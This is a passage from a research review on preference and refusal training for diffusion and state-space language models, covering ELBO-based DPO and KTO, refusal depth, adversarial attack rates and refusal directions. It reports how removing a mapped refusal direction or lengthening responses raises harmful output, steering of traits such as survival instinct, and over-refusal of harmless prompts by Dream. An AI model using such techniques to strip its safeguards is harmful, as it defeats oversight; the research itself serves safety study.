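Even a perfect estimate of the ELBO is not the log-probability. Zhu and colleagues argue that the difference is negligible for a well-trained model and that the form of the DPO loss reduces its effect. If the ELBO is below the log-probability by the same amount for the model and the reference model, the error cancels.

The gap between the ELBO and the exact log-probability can change during training, however. Suppose "Good morning" is a rejected response and training changes the probabilities of its two routes from 0.40 and 0.10 to 0.49 and 0.01. The ELBO drops from −1.61 to −2.66, which would lower the DPO loss even though the exact probability is still 0.25. Raising the lower bound on a chosen response eventually forces its probability up, but lowering the bound on a rejected response doesn't guarantee that its probability will fall.

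The ELBO also describes a model that fills in tokens in random order. In practice, developers keep the most confident predictions or generate the text in blocks, so the actual probability of a response can differ from the one that training adjusts. A direct test of how much either problem matters for a model like LLaDA would count how often the model shows some unwanted habit before and after training and compare the difference with the change in the ELBO.

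### LLaDA 1.5's data and gains

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA on 350,000 preference pairs to make LLaDA 1.5. They collected the pairs internally, removed duplicates and low-quality samples, ranked the rest with a reward model, and replaced some chosen responses with outputs from stronger language models. About 35% of the pairs concern creative writing, 18% factual questions, 14% mathematics, and a small share safety. They report this breakdown but do not announce a release of the data. LLaDA 1.5 therefore shows that DPO can be adapted to diffusion models, but provides little evidence about reusing UltraFeedback or Tülu 3 on them.

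Training with eight draws takes about eight times as much compute as training with one, but the whole run took about 405 GPU hours, less than 0.5% of the compute used for pretraining.

LLaDA 1.5 beat LLaDA on all nine benchmarks in the main comparison. Besides the gains in the table above, its score rose from 33.3 to 36.9 on the science questions of GPQA, from 41.0 to 42.8 on MBPP and from 7.2 to 7.3 on MT-Bench. On MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test outside that comparison, its score fell from 37.0 to 35.7.

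These gains reflect both training and decoding settings. For each model and benchmark, Zhu and colleagues tried several answer lengths and block lengths and reported the best result. On IFEval, for example, LLaDA's best setting generated all 512 positions as one block, while LLaDA 1.5's used blocks of 32. Decoding settings can affect scores more than preference training does. Nie and colleagues had reported 26.6 for LLaDA on MATH, and Zhu and colleagues got 42.2 from the same model with new settings. Preference training then added 0.4. The ten-point gap in mathematics between Dream and a transformer trained on Tülu 3 is smaller than the 15.6-point difference between those two LLaDA results.

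### Unpaired preferences and UltraFeedback

Public preference data has reached a diffusion model by another method. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, adapted Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable. They call the result ELBO-KTO. The loss for one response is

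$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\big(1 - \sigma\big(\beta\, q\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})\big)\big), \qquad \hat{r} = \hat{B}_\theta(y) - \hat{B}_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $q$ is 1 for a desirable response and −1 for an undesirable one, $\lambda$ is a weight for each class, and $\bar{r}$ is the average of $\hat{r}$ over the batch. Suppose a batch has two responses, and training has raised the ELBO of the desirable one by 3 and that of the undesirable one by 1. The average is 2, so the centered values are +1 and −1, and both count as successes. As in DPO, only the relative change matters. Subtracting the average raised the rate at which the tuned model beat the original by 5 to 9 percentage points in three tests.

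Each training example needs ELBOs for one response instead of two, which roughly halves memory use. The method also works with thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, which doesn't come in pairs.

Jindal and colleagues trained LLaDA on two public datasets. One was kto-mix-14k, with about 13,500 labeled responses for training. The other was a binarized UltraFeedback, whose 61,100 pairs they split into separate desirable and undesirable responses. GPT-4o mini then compared LLaDA's answers to held-out prompts before and after training. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained LLaDA won, with ties counted as half.

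| Answers compared with LLaDA's | kto-mix-14k | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA tuned with ELBO-KTO | 65.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 57.2 | 60.3 |
| The dataset's chosen responses | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| The dataset's rejected responses | 47.3 | 40.0 |

The tuned models scored 63.8% and 62.2% with a newer judge, GPT-4.1 mini. So UltraFeedback can be used for preference training on a diffusion model. The tuned model did about as well as the dataset's chosen responses, which other models wrote.

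The comparison with LLaDA 1.5 gives the ELBO-KTO models an advantage, because they were trained on the same kind of prompts as the test and LLaDA 1.5 was not. Their lead on UltraFeedback is only two points. Still, 61,100 public pairs produced about the same improvement on these prompts as 350,000 private ones.

Training on UltraFeedback did little harm to scores on other benchmarks. The GSM8K score rose from 79.5 to 82.8, MMLU and GPQA scores rose by less than a point, HumanEval stayed the same, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 0.8. Jindal and colleagues did not train a transformer in the same way, so we cannot tell from their results whether the dataset has the same effect on both kinds of model. Llama 3 8B Instruct would suit such a comparison because it is the same size as LLaDA and scores similarly on many benchmarks.

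### Steering the output with a reward model

Preference data can also influence a diffusion model without changing its weights. Tae and colleagues trained a reward model, an ordinary Mistral transformer, on human preferences. At every step of generation, they fed it TESS 2's unfinished answer, calculated how to change the answer to increase the reward, and shifted the prediction slightly in that direction. This is possible because TESS 2 has a rough draft of the whole answer at every step, whereas a left-to-right model has only the beginning.

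A small shift raised TESS 2's AlpacaEval score by about three points, but a very large one made the model output mostly dashes, which the reward model still scored highly.

Other recent methods, including *FEROM*, train diffusion models with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and learns to favor those with higher rewards. These methods can reuse the prompts of a public dataset but have less use for the stored responses, which make up most of UltraFeedback and Tülu 3.

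### Which parts developers reused

Developers took the text of the datasets as it was and changed nearly everything that turns the text into a training signal.

| Part of the pipeline | Change for a masked diffusion model |
|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | None |
| Frozen reference model | None |
| Multi-turn dialogues | One response at a time, with the earlier turns as the prompt |
| SFT loss | Predicts masked tokens, with a weight for the masking rate |
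| Padding | Becomes part of the response and teaches its length |
| DPO and KTO formulas | Same form, with ELBO estimates in place of log-probabilities |
| Random sampling in the preference loss | New; several draws, shared with the reference model |
| Text generation | New; choice of answer length, block length and predictions to keep |

The second premise holds in a weaker form. A model can train on the data with an estimate of a lower bound on the probabilities instead of their exact values, provided the estimate is good enough for the loss. One random mask is enough for instruction tuning. Preference training needs more computation and is less closely tied to what the model writes.

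TESS 2 is the only work covered here that compares the behavior of a diffusion model and a transformer trained on the same instruction data. It found that they performed similarly in question answering but very differently in reasoning. No such comparison exists yet for preference data. Running ELBO-KTO on LLaDA and ordinary KTO on a transformer, with the same UltraFeedback responses and the same judge, would provide one.

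## Refusal training when text is not written left to right

The safety examples in Tülu 3 and Dolci pair harmful requests with complete refusals, but a transformer trained on them mostly learns how to begin a refusal. A diffusion model can fill in the beginning of a response last, so it may learn something different from the same examples.

### Why a transformer learns mainly the opening

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained Llama 2 and Gemma models with their base versions. Safety training had changed the predictions for the first few tokens of a response far more than for later ones. A base model could already continue a refusal when given its first words, so a model can seem safe after learning little more than to start with "I'm sorry".

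Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace this to the tendency of left-to-right models to continue as they started. In SFT, the gradient on the correct token's score has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's current probability for that token. Suppose a base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.02 after a harmful request, so the gradient is 0.98. Once the text reads "Sorry, I can't help with", the model gives "that" a probability of 0.95, and the gradient is only 0.05. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model is nearly certain of the later tokens, both SFT and DPO leave its predictions at those positions almost unchanged.

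Real models are less certain than the proof assumes. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to about 0.5, where the average push is still half its maximum. The argument explains why the model learns less at later tokens, but not why it would learn almost nothing there.

Other training methods affect tokens later in the response, even in transformers. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a version of DPO that trains in stages suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 about three times as strongly as standard DPO, with an average of 9.0 compared with 3.3. Lyu and colleagues reused existing safety data to train Llama 2 7B Chat to return to a refusal after a response had gone wrong partway through. On 200 harmful requests, the success rate of the most effective of four adversarial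 tests fell from 34.5% to 2.5%.

### One answer filled in two orders

Diffusion SFT hides random tokens of the example response, so the network sometimes has to predict the end of a refusal while its opening is also hidden. The later words are then no longer easy to predict, so the argument made for transformers does not apply directly.

Imagine a library assistant that must not renew reserved books. It could answer "Sorry, I can't renew that book today" or "Sure, I can renew that book today". Each answer has seven words, and the table shows two ways of filling them in.

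| Step | Opening first | Ending first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorry, I □ □ □ □ □ | □ □ □ □ □ book today |
| 2 | Sorry, I can't renew □ □ □ | □ □ □ renew that book today |
| 3 | Sorry, I can't renew that book today | Sorry, I can't renew that book today |

In the middle column, the assistant commits to refusing at step 1. In the right column, both answers are still possible after step 2. If the assistant had written a different ending first, such as "enjoy the book", it would have been unlikely to open with "Sorry".

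Diffusion models can write tokens in any order, but in practice they tend to write from left to right. In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) had LLaDA write 128-token responses in 32 steps and recorded the positions of the new tokens at each step. The average position moved right almost linearly for both harmless and harmful prompts. Dream and MMaDA also tended to write from left to right.

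### Scores on standard safety tests

Diffusion models do about as well as transformers on existing safety tests. *The Devil behind the mask* (Wen, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compared four diffusion models with two transformers on three collections of harmful requests. On plain requests, the diffusion models were generally as safe or slightly safer.

However, the diffusion models differed a lot from one another. On HarmBench, one of the three collections, Dream gave harmful answers to 0% of plain requests, LLaDA to 17.7% and MMaDA to 29.0%. Their developers trained them on different data, so the similar scores of the two kinds of model do not show that the same refusal examples affected both in the same way.

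Changing the order of generation has little effect on how often models give harmful answers to plain requests. *TrustLDM* (Mo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5, LLaDA-MoE and Dream with six orders, including strictly right to left. Averaged over the models, no order produced harmful answers more than 2% of the time. Some answers may have been harmless because they were empty. Dream often outputs little besides end-of-sequence tokens when writing right to left.

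Response length mattered more. With 128 or 256 positions to fill, the models gave harmful answers about 1% of the time, but with 1,024 positions the rate rose to about 14%. A transformer generates its first word without any information about how long the answer may become, whereas a diffusion model processes all the empty positions from the first step, so the length setting can affect whether it refuses. Reports of a diffusion model's safety score therefore need to include the length used.

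Diffusion models also showed safety failures specific to their way of generating, which tests designed for transformers can miss.

### Early steps and early positions

The first tokens a transformer generates are also the first tokens of its response, but a diffusion model can start by generating tokens elsewhere in the response.

In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) compared LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5 with LLaDA's base model on 150 harmful prompts. At each generation step, they measured how much the safety-trained models' predictions for the next token to fill in differed from the base model's. The difference was large at first but shrank quickly, whether positions were filled from left to right, by confidence or at random. Refusal training is therefore shallow in these models too, but its effect is concentrated in the first generation steps rather than the first token positions. This is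 probably because a few visible words of a refusal make the rest easy to predict wherever they appear, so the models have the most to learn when nearly everything is masked.

The position of a refusal still matters when text is not written left to right. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) placed the same short refusal at different points in an otherwise masked 128-token response before generation began. The table shows what percentage of two base models' answers were harmful.

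| Model | No refusal placed | At the start | 12.5% of the way in | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA base | 86.3 | 7.7 | 16.6 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Dream base | 66.5 | 10.9 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 48.6 | 60.4 |

In LLaDA, adding a refusal even three-quarters of the way through the answer halved the rate of harmful answers. In Dream it had little effect, perhaps because Dream started from the weights of a left-to-right model. An automated judge rated the answers and may have marked some as safe simply because they contained the refusal. The instruction-tuned versions gave harmful answers only 1.3% and 1.9% of the time without an added refusal.

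Wang, Shi and colleagues also varied the step at which they intervened. When "sorry" or "can't" was the model's top prediction at that step, they made the software keep it. This made the base models safer when done in the first few steps but had little effect after step 8.

### Training the model to stop at any position

The A2D method trains a diffusion model to predict the end-of-sequence token wherever it finds a gap in a harmful answer. It keeps the usual diffusion SFT loss but changes the target for each masked token $y_i$ of a response $y$ to

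$$y_i^\star = \begin{cases} \text{end} & \text{if } y \text{ is harmful} \\ y_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If renewing the reserved book counted as harmful, one training example might be "Sure, I □ renew that □ today". The target for both gaps would be the end-of-sequence token instead of "can" and "book". In safe answers, including refusals, the targets are the original words. Because the masking rate varies, the model is trained to stop at every stage of generation.

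Jeung and colleagues took 30,000 examples from BeaverTails, an existing safety dataset, and changed the targets for the harmful responses, which required no new text. An instruction dataset like Tülu 3 could supply the safe answers but not the harmful ones, because it pairs harmful requests with refusals. Preference data can supply both if its rejected responses are harmful.

They compared A2D with three other ways of training on BeaverTails data. Refusal training used refusals of harmful prompts, SFT used only the safe examples, and the third method was the low-noise version of DPO developed for LLaDA 1.5. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to plain requests, the average percentage across those requests and four adversarial tests, and the percentage of 70 long prompts that each model answered, all of which look dangerous but are harmless.

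| Model | Added training | Harmful, plain requests | Harmful, all five tests | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | None | 14.6 | 60.2 | 55.7 |
| LLaDA | Refusal training | 5.0 | 51.5 | 25.7 |
| LLaDA | SFT on safe examples | 44.0 | 59.3 | – |
| LLaDA | Low-noise DPO | 2.5 | 21.6 | 44.3 |
| LLaDA | A2D | 2.1 | 6.8 | 47.1 |
| Dream | None | 0.2 | 40.2 | 14.3 |
| Dream | Refusal training | 0.0 | 36.4 | 4.3 |
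| Dream | SFT on safe examples | 31.5 | 59.2 | – |
| Dream | Low-noise DPO | 0.0 | 22.7 | 12.9 |
| Dream | A2D | 0.0 | 2.8 | 12.9 |

Training LLaDA on ordinary refusal examples cut its rate of harmful responses to plain requests by two-thirds. It helped much less on the adversarial tests and made the model refuse many more harmless prompts. Preference training and A2D did better on both the adversarial tests and the harmless prompts. The methods differed in which parts of the data they used as well as in their loss functions. The study did not train a transformer on the same examples, so it is unclear how much of the weakness of refusal training is specific to diffusion.

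The effect on over-refusal depends on the test. On XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones, A2D caused no refusals, while refusal training and low-noise DPO caused some. On the longer prompts in the table, LLaDA answered 33 of 70 after A2D, down from 39, but LLaDA 1.5 answered 38, up from 32, so these differences may be chance. Dream answered only ten of the 70 even before any added training, so its excellent safety scores partly reflect over-refusal.

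A2D had little effect on other abilities. LLaDA's average mathematics score fell from 41.4 to 40.6 with A2D and to 37.0 with refusal training. Using the end-of-sequence token as the refusal signal probably helped, because diffusion models already often predict it as padding. Replacing it with an unfamiliar symbol or an ordinary word lowered MMLU scores by 3 to 8 points.

The software can also use the same token to refuse early, stopping at once if the token's probability at the first open position exceeds 0.9 in the first step. This made refusals six times faster and rejected 1.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

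### Training refusals into the middle of the response

Xie and colleagues chose a narrower target, tokens 20 to 60 of the response. They argue that attackers can easily influence the opening of a diffusion model's answer but have trouble reaching the middle. Their method, MOSA, rewards the model for making a refusal likely somewhere in that window:

$$R = S(s_{\text{safe}}) - S(s_{\text{harm}}), \qquad S(s) = \max_{20 \le k \le 60} \sum_{j=1}^{|s|} \log p_\theta(s_j \text{ at position } k+j-1)$$

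Here $s_{\text{safe}}$ is a stock refusal and $s_{\text{harm}}$ is a stock phrase from a harmful answer. The score $S$ is a phrase's highest log-probability at any position in the window. If the refusal has a log-probability of −20 at position 20 and −6 at position 34, its score is −6. If the harmful phrase scores −15, the reward is −6 − (−15) = 9. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its original version. Each refusal contains an end-of-sequence token, which limits the length of a bad answer even if it doesn't open with a refusal.

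This training reused 3,000 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and needed only a short list of stock phrases instead of full responses. To test the choice of position, Xie and colleagues trained a second copy of LLaDA the same way but rewarded refusals at the start. Across eight adversarial tests on HarmBench, the average attack success rate was 74% for the original model, 30% for the copy trained on opening tokens and 8% for the copy trained with MOSA.

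The result is good evidence that training beyond the opening helps, but weaker evidence for their claim that middle tokens matter most, because their tests of that claim used different wording at different positions. Wang, Shi and colleagues kept the wording the same across positions and found the strongest effect at the start.

Xie and colleagues report no test of over-refusal, though MOSA particularly needs one. All its training prompts were harmful, so only the KL penalty discouraged the model from refusing harmless requests. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks fell only slightly, for example from 69.8 to 68.3 on GSM8K, but school mathematics problems rarely resemble harmful requests, so they are a weak test of over-refusal.

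### Keeping a refusal the model has already predicted

A diffusion model can also predict a refusal and then lose it, because the software discards many of each step's predictions. Wang, Shi and colleagues looked for words associated with refusing among these temporary predictions:

| Final answer | Refusal signal appeared | Software kept it | Average persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 |
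| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98% | 21.3 |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 2% | 4.9 |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.8 |

Refusal-Aware Early Commitment requires no training or data. When a refusal signal appears early and persists, the software locks it in so that later steps can't overwrite it. This made both LLaDA and Dream safer and largely preserved their other abilities.

A diffusion model can therefore give an unsafe answer even if it learned something from its refusal examples. The signal was weaker and briefer in unsafe answers, so the training had worked better in some cases than in others, but part of the failure came from how the software turned predictions into text. Someone comparing a dataset's effect on LLaDA and on a transformer could wrongly blame the data for that part.

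## Whether the trained behavior is represented in the same way inside

A diffusion model can predict a refusal internally and still write a harmful answer. Two models can also give the same answers for different reasons. Suppose one model refuses harmful requests and another refuses any request that contains a word such as "poison". If every harmful request in a test contains such a word and no harmless one does, both models get the same score. But the second model would also refuse to say which garden plants are poisonous to cats, and would answer a harmful request phrased in neutral words.

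*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained many transformer classifiers that all had perfect accuracy on familiar data but followed different rules on unfamiliar data. The way a classifier represented the familiar data predicted which rule it would follow. In one setting, though, disabling the predictive structure did not change the behavior, so the structure did not cause the classifier to follow the rule. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) found that features that causally contribute to a model's answers predict its accuracy on new inputs better than features that don't. Experiments that change a model's activations are therefore more informative than measurements of how similar two models' representations are.

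### Steering two models tuned on OpenHermes

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, ran what seems to be the first controlled comparison of this kind, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and BTLM-3B, a transformer of nearly the same size. Both models were pretrained on SlimPajama, and the team tuned both on OpenHermes 2.5.

In both architectures, each token has a vector that passes from layer to layer, and every layer adds its output to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A steering vector is a fixed vector that software adds to the residual stream to make some behavior more or less likely. To build one, Paulo and colleagues took two-choice questions, such as whether the assistant consents to a change in how it speaks. They showed the model each question twice, once with the answer that fits the behavior $z$ and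 once with the opposite answer. The steering vector for layer $\ell$ is the difference between the average activations at the answer letter:

$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid z] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{not } z]$$

If the averages are (2, 1) and (1, 1), the vector is their difference, (1, 0). Adding it twice moves an activation of (0.5, 3) to (2.5, 3). Subtracting it should make the behavior less likely.

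The steering experiments covered seven behaviors: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction), hallucination, a preference for immediate reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. Steering changed the probability of a behavior by at most about 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. A change of 0.15 would take a model from choosing an answer 50% of the time to 65%. Steering had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal in either model.

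So the method works on both architectures, but this is weak evidence that OpenHermes had the same effect on them. Each model received a vector computed from its own activations, and the team did not compare the vectors. They also did not steer the models before tuning, so the directions may come from pretraining on SlimPajama. The two behaviors that matter most for alignment gave the weakest results, perhaps because choosing between two letters is a poor stand-in for refusing a request.

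Recurrent models can also be steered through their state. The team computed a vector from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English" and added it to the state of an RWKV model once, just before the response. When asked for a story about dogs, the model wrote it in French. Steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, probably because a change to the residual stream already reaches the state.

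### Correct answers inside models trained to give wrong ones

Paulo and colleagues also trained Mamba and BTLM on identical examples from eleven tasks. In each task, the model learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict the correct answer on easy questions with Alice in the prompt. They tested whether these probes would still predict the correct answer on hard questions with Bob in the prompt.

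They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5. Six probing methods averaged between 0.71 and 0.78 in Mamba and between 0.66 and 0.75 in BTLM. (The paper's summary gives 0.52 for one BTLM method, apparently a copying error, because the eleven results behind it average 0.71.)

The models' scores are also similar on individual tasks. Averaged over the methods, they differ by 0.05 or less on ten of the eleven tasks. The exception is a set of science questions, where Mamba scored 0.85 and BTLM 0.65. In both models, probes worked very well on sentiment and no better than chance on modular addition and squaring. A detector that used the probes' outputs to flag prompts mentioning Bob worked slightly less well in Mamba (0.76 to 0.82) than in BTLM (0.81 to 0.85).

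Compared with the steering results, this is better evidence that the same training text can leave similar information inside both architectures. However, the trained behavior was artificial, and each model again had its own probes.

### Mapping a refusal direction from one model to another

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested whether a direction found in one architecture works in another. They used finished models from several developers: the transformers Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the attention-free Falcon-Mamba 7B, the recurrent RWKV-6 and the hybrid Zamba2 7B. They did not train the models on a common alignment dataset, so their study concerns how refusal is represented, not where it came from.

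A refusal direction is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. It cannot be copied directly from Llama to Falcon-Mamba, because the thousands of numbers in an activation have no common order or meaning. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore ran the same prompts through both models and looked for the rotation that best lines up the two sets of activations:

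$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert R X_s - X_t \rVert_F$$

Each column of $X_s$ is the source model's activation for one prompt, and the same column of $X_t$ is the target model's activation for that prompt. Because $R^\top R = I$, $R$ can rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it.

Suppose three prompts have activations (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, 0) in one model and (0, 2), (−1, 0) and (0, −2) in another. A 90-degree counterclockwise rotation maps the first model's activations exactly onto the second's, and it maps a refusal direction along the first axis to one along the second. If the first prompt's activation in the second model were (0, 5) instead, no rotation could match all three pairs, because rotations preserve distances.

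To test the mapped direction, Bosco and Srinivasan removed it from the target model's activations while the model answered harmful prompts. If refusal depends on that direction, harmful answers should become more common. The table gives the percentage of prompts that received a harmful answer when the direction came from Llama.

| Target model and location | Unchanged | Mapped direction removed | Random direction removed |
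|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5 | 44.0 | 9.0 |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0 | 54.7 | 32.3 |
| Zamba2, Mamba layers | 8.9 | 93.3 | 22.8 |
| Zamba2, attention layers | 8.9 | 16.7 | 8.9 |

Falcon-Mamba gives the clearest result. Removing its own refusal direction raised the rate to 41.5%, and removing the direction mapped from Llama had about the same effect. Removing a direction mapped from Mistral raised the rate to 45.0%. The answers remained coherent, and the automated judge agreed with human raters on 94.8% of the Falcon-Mamba answers they checked.

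The RWKV-6 result is weaker because removing a random direction produced harmful answers to a third of the prompts. Removing the refusal direction still had a larger effect, but this part of the model seems sensitive to almost any change. In Zamba2's attention layers, the confidence intervals for the mapped and random directions overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. Only 13 of the model's 81 layers are attention layers, which may be why removing the direction from the more numerous Mamba layers had a far larger effect.

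### How strong the evidence for a shared representation is

Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that refusal is one representation shared across architectures. They chose a rotation to map directions from the source model to the target because a more flexible map could produce the target's refusal direction from almost any source direction. With such a map, even a random direction sometimes partly aligned with the target's refusal direction.

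Several controls support the mapping. Fitting the rotation on mismatched prompts lowered the AUROC of a mapped harm probe from 1.00 to 0.33, so an arbitrary rotation does not work. On harmful and harmless prompts matched for length and wording, a probe limited to surface features scored 0.54, while a probe of Falcon-Mamba's activations scored 0.99. The activations therefore carry information about the content of a request, not just its wording.

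But requiring the map to be a rotation is not very restrictive, because for any two directions, some rotation carries one onto the other. Bosco and Srinivasan fitted their rotation on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, so a good fit almost automatically carries the average difference between the two groups in one model onto the average difference in the other. In Falcon-Mamba, the mapped and native directions had a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means identical. Removing the mapped direction was nearly the same operation as removing the native one, so one would expect similar results.

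The fit also depended on first rescaling each activation dimension. Without that step, the cosine similarity was 0.68 for Llama's direction and 0.35 for Mistral's, and removing the mapped direction barely changed Falcon-Mamba's refusals. Rotation alone therefore does not align the two spaces.

Another test left out one of eight categories of prompts at a time. On the hardest category, discrimination, Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78 and the mapped probe scored 0.75, and the two scores rose and fell together across the categories. Bosco and Srinivasan take this as evidence that the map captured more than the target's refusal direction. But two probes that read the same activations along nearly the same direction would score lower on the same categories anyway.

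The experiment establishes that refusal in a model without attention depends on a direction much like the one in transformers, and that matching prompts are enough to find it. To show that the models share more than a division into harmful and harmless, one could fit the rotation on ordinary text with no harmful requests and then use it to map the refusal direction. If removing the mapped direction still suppressed refusal, the correspondence could not be a product of the fitting prompts.

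Falcon-Mamba also shows the risk of relying on probes alone, because a probe can find information that refusal does not depend on. Its step size, which controls how strongly each token updates the state, predicted whether a request was harmful with an AUROC of 0.95. But when Bosco and Srinivasan replaced the step size with a constant, the model refused 95.8% of 24 test prompts, compared with 91.7% before.

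### Comparisons of features and whole sentences

Other researchers have compared Mamba with transformers more broadly, often using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Towards Universality* (2024) found that most features in a Mamba model had close counterparts in a transformer. Both models also used the same basic algorithm to continue a repeated sequence, with a small difference in how it operated. Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared Mamba-130m with Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens and found no systematic divergence. However, 99.98% of Mamba's features scored near the top of the similarity scale, so the measure may not distinguish well between close and loose matches.

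Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, found a clearer difference. They gave 200 short texts to a Mamba model and four transformers, each with between 1 and 2 billion parameters, and averaged each model's activations over the tokens of each text. They then set aside the code and foreign-language texts and, for each of the remaining 160, checked whether the same other text had the most similar activations in two models. For example, two models match on "The cat slept" if "The dog slept" is the closest text in both.

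At the final layer, pairs of transformers agreed on 38.8% of the 160 texts, and pairs that included Mamba agreed on 23.0%. On a second set of texts, the figures were 47.4% and 30.6%. Chance agreement is 0.6%, so Mamba's representations are clearly related to those of the transformers, but the four pairs that included Mamba had the lowest agreement of the ten pairs both times.

The gap depends on depth, and was close to zero three-quarters of the way through the models. In the last layer, activations changed substantially and in similar ways in three of the transformers, while Mamba's changed less and in a different direction. Averaging over tokens may also put Mamba at a disadvantage, since its last token separated the types of text better than the average did.

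Gabriel and colleagues' result is compatible with a shared refusal direction, because two models can agree on a broad distinction such as harmful versus harmless while arranging individual sentences differently. A rotation does not change which points are closest together, so if rotation alone matched Mamba and the transformers perfectly, they would agree on every nearest neighbor. Their actual agreement is far lower.

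We can also infer little about performance from this kind of similarity. Gabriel and colleagues found that a question's position in the space shared by the five models predicted whether Pythia would answer it correctly, but the position merely reflected the type of question, since Pythia failed every arithmetic question and answered most factual ones correctly. Among factual questions alone, they detected no effect.

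### Fine-tuning changes different layers

The same dataset may also change different parts of the two architectures. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) measured two properties of every layer. Necessity is how much the model's loss rises when the layer is skipped, and plasticity is how much fine-tuning changes the layer's weights. They ranked the layers by each property and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, so the most necessary layers also change most, while −1 means the rankings are reversed, so the most necessary layers change least.

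In every transformer with up to 14 billion parameters, the correlation between how necessary a layer was and how much fine-tuning changed it was negative. The early layers were the most necessary, and fine-tuning mostly changed the late ones. The correlation was positive in Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, where the middle layers changed the most. Full fine-tuning and LoRA gave the same pattern.

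The division between architectures is not absolute. RWKV-6 had a correlation of +0.54, but the hybrid Zamba2 (+0.05) and Falcon-Mamba (−0.02) were close to zero, as were the two largest transformers, with 32 and 70 billion parameters. Falcon-Mamba, which gave the clearest refusal result, is therefore a borderline case on this measure.

In the hybrid model Zamba2, attention blocks make up about 17% of the layers. They received 36% of the LoRA changes but accounted for only 10% of the total necessity. Instruction tuning might also change attention layers disproportionately in other hybrids, but Zamba2 is the only one Abbes and colleagues examined.

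How well a model retains earlier training can depend on which layers are changed. Abbes and colleagues trained models on one task and then on another, changing the same few layers both times, and measured how much perplexity on the first task rose. In transformers, it rose by a factor of 3.24 when they changed the most plastic layers and 2.33 when they changed the least plastic ones. In state-space models, the factors were 2.11 and 2.00, too close to tell apart.

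SFT and DPO are also successive rounds of training, so a preference dataset might overwrite earlier instruction tuning differently in a transformer and in Mamba. This remains a conjecture, because the study used benchmarks in areas such as programming, mathematics and question answering, not alignment data. Changes in different layers don't necessarily mean that the models learned different behavior, but a technique designed to edit or monitor the late layers of a tuned transformer may miss much of what the same data changed if it is applied to Mamba.

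### Shared pretraining text as an alternative explanation

Two models that represent refusal similarly after alignment training may already have been similar before it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) compared chat models with their base models. The base models do not refuse harmful requests by default, but the refusal direction was about as strong in their activations as in those of the chat models. Safety training apparently links refusal to a distinction the base model already represents.

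State-space models also seem to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones before safety training. Bosco and Srinivasan could detect harmful requests in five base Mamba models, with AUROC scores of 0.89 to 0.99. In Codestral-Mamba, a code model that rarely refuses, a probe separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, but strengthening the refusal direction never produced a coherent refusal. Two architectures could therefore develop similar refusal directions even if their developers used completely different safety data.

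Gabriel and colleagues' five models were also base models, so alignment data cannot explain any of the similarity they found. Pretraining text can explain it, because most models learn from overlapping collections of web pages, and even separate collections would share the structure of the language. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) found that small models represent emotions in similar ways, but could not determine whether the cause was overlapping training text or the way English describes emotions.

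A shared corpus does not remove every difference, however. Mamba and Pythia were both pretrained on the Pile, yet at the final layer they agreed less than any two of the transformers in Gabriel and colleagues' study, most of which had learned from different corpora. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) provides weaker evidence that architecture matters. By one measure, architecture predicted the similarity of middle layers better than the developer or the data source did, but another measure was inconclusive. All four models in that study use attention, and it mainly compared models that attend only to earlier tokens with one that attends in both directions.

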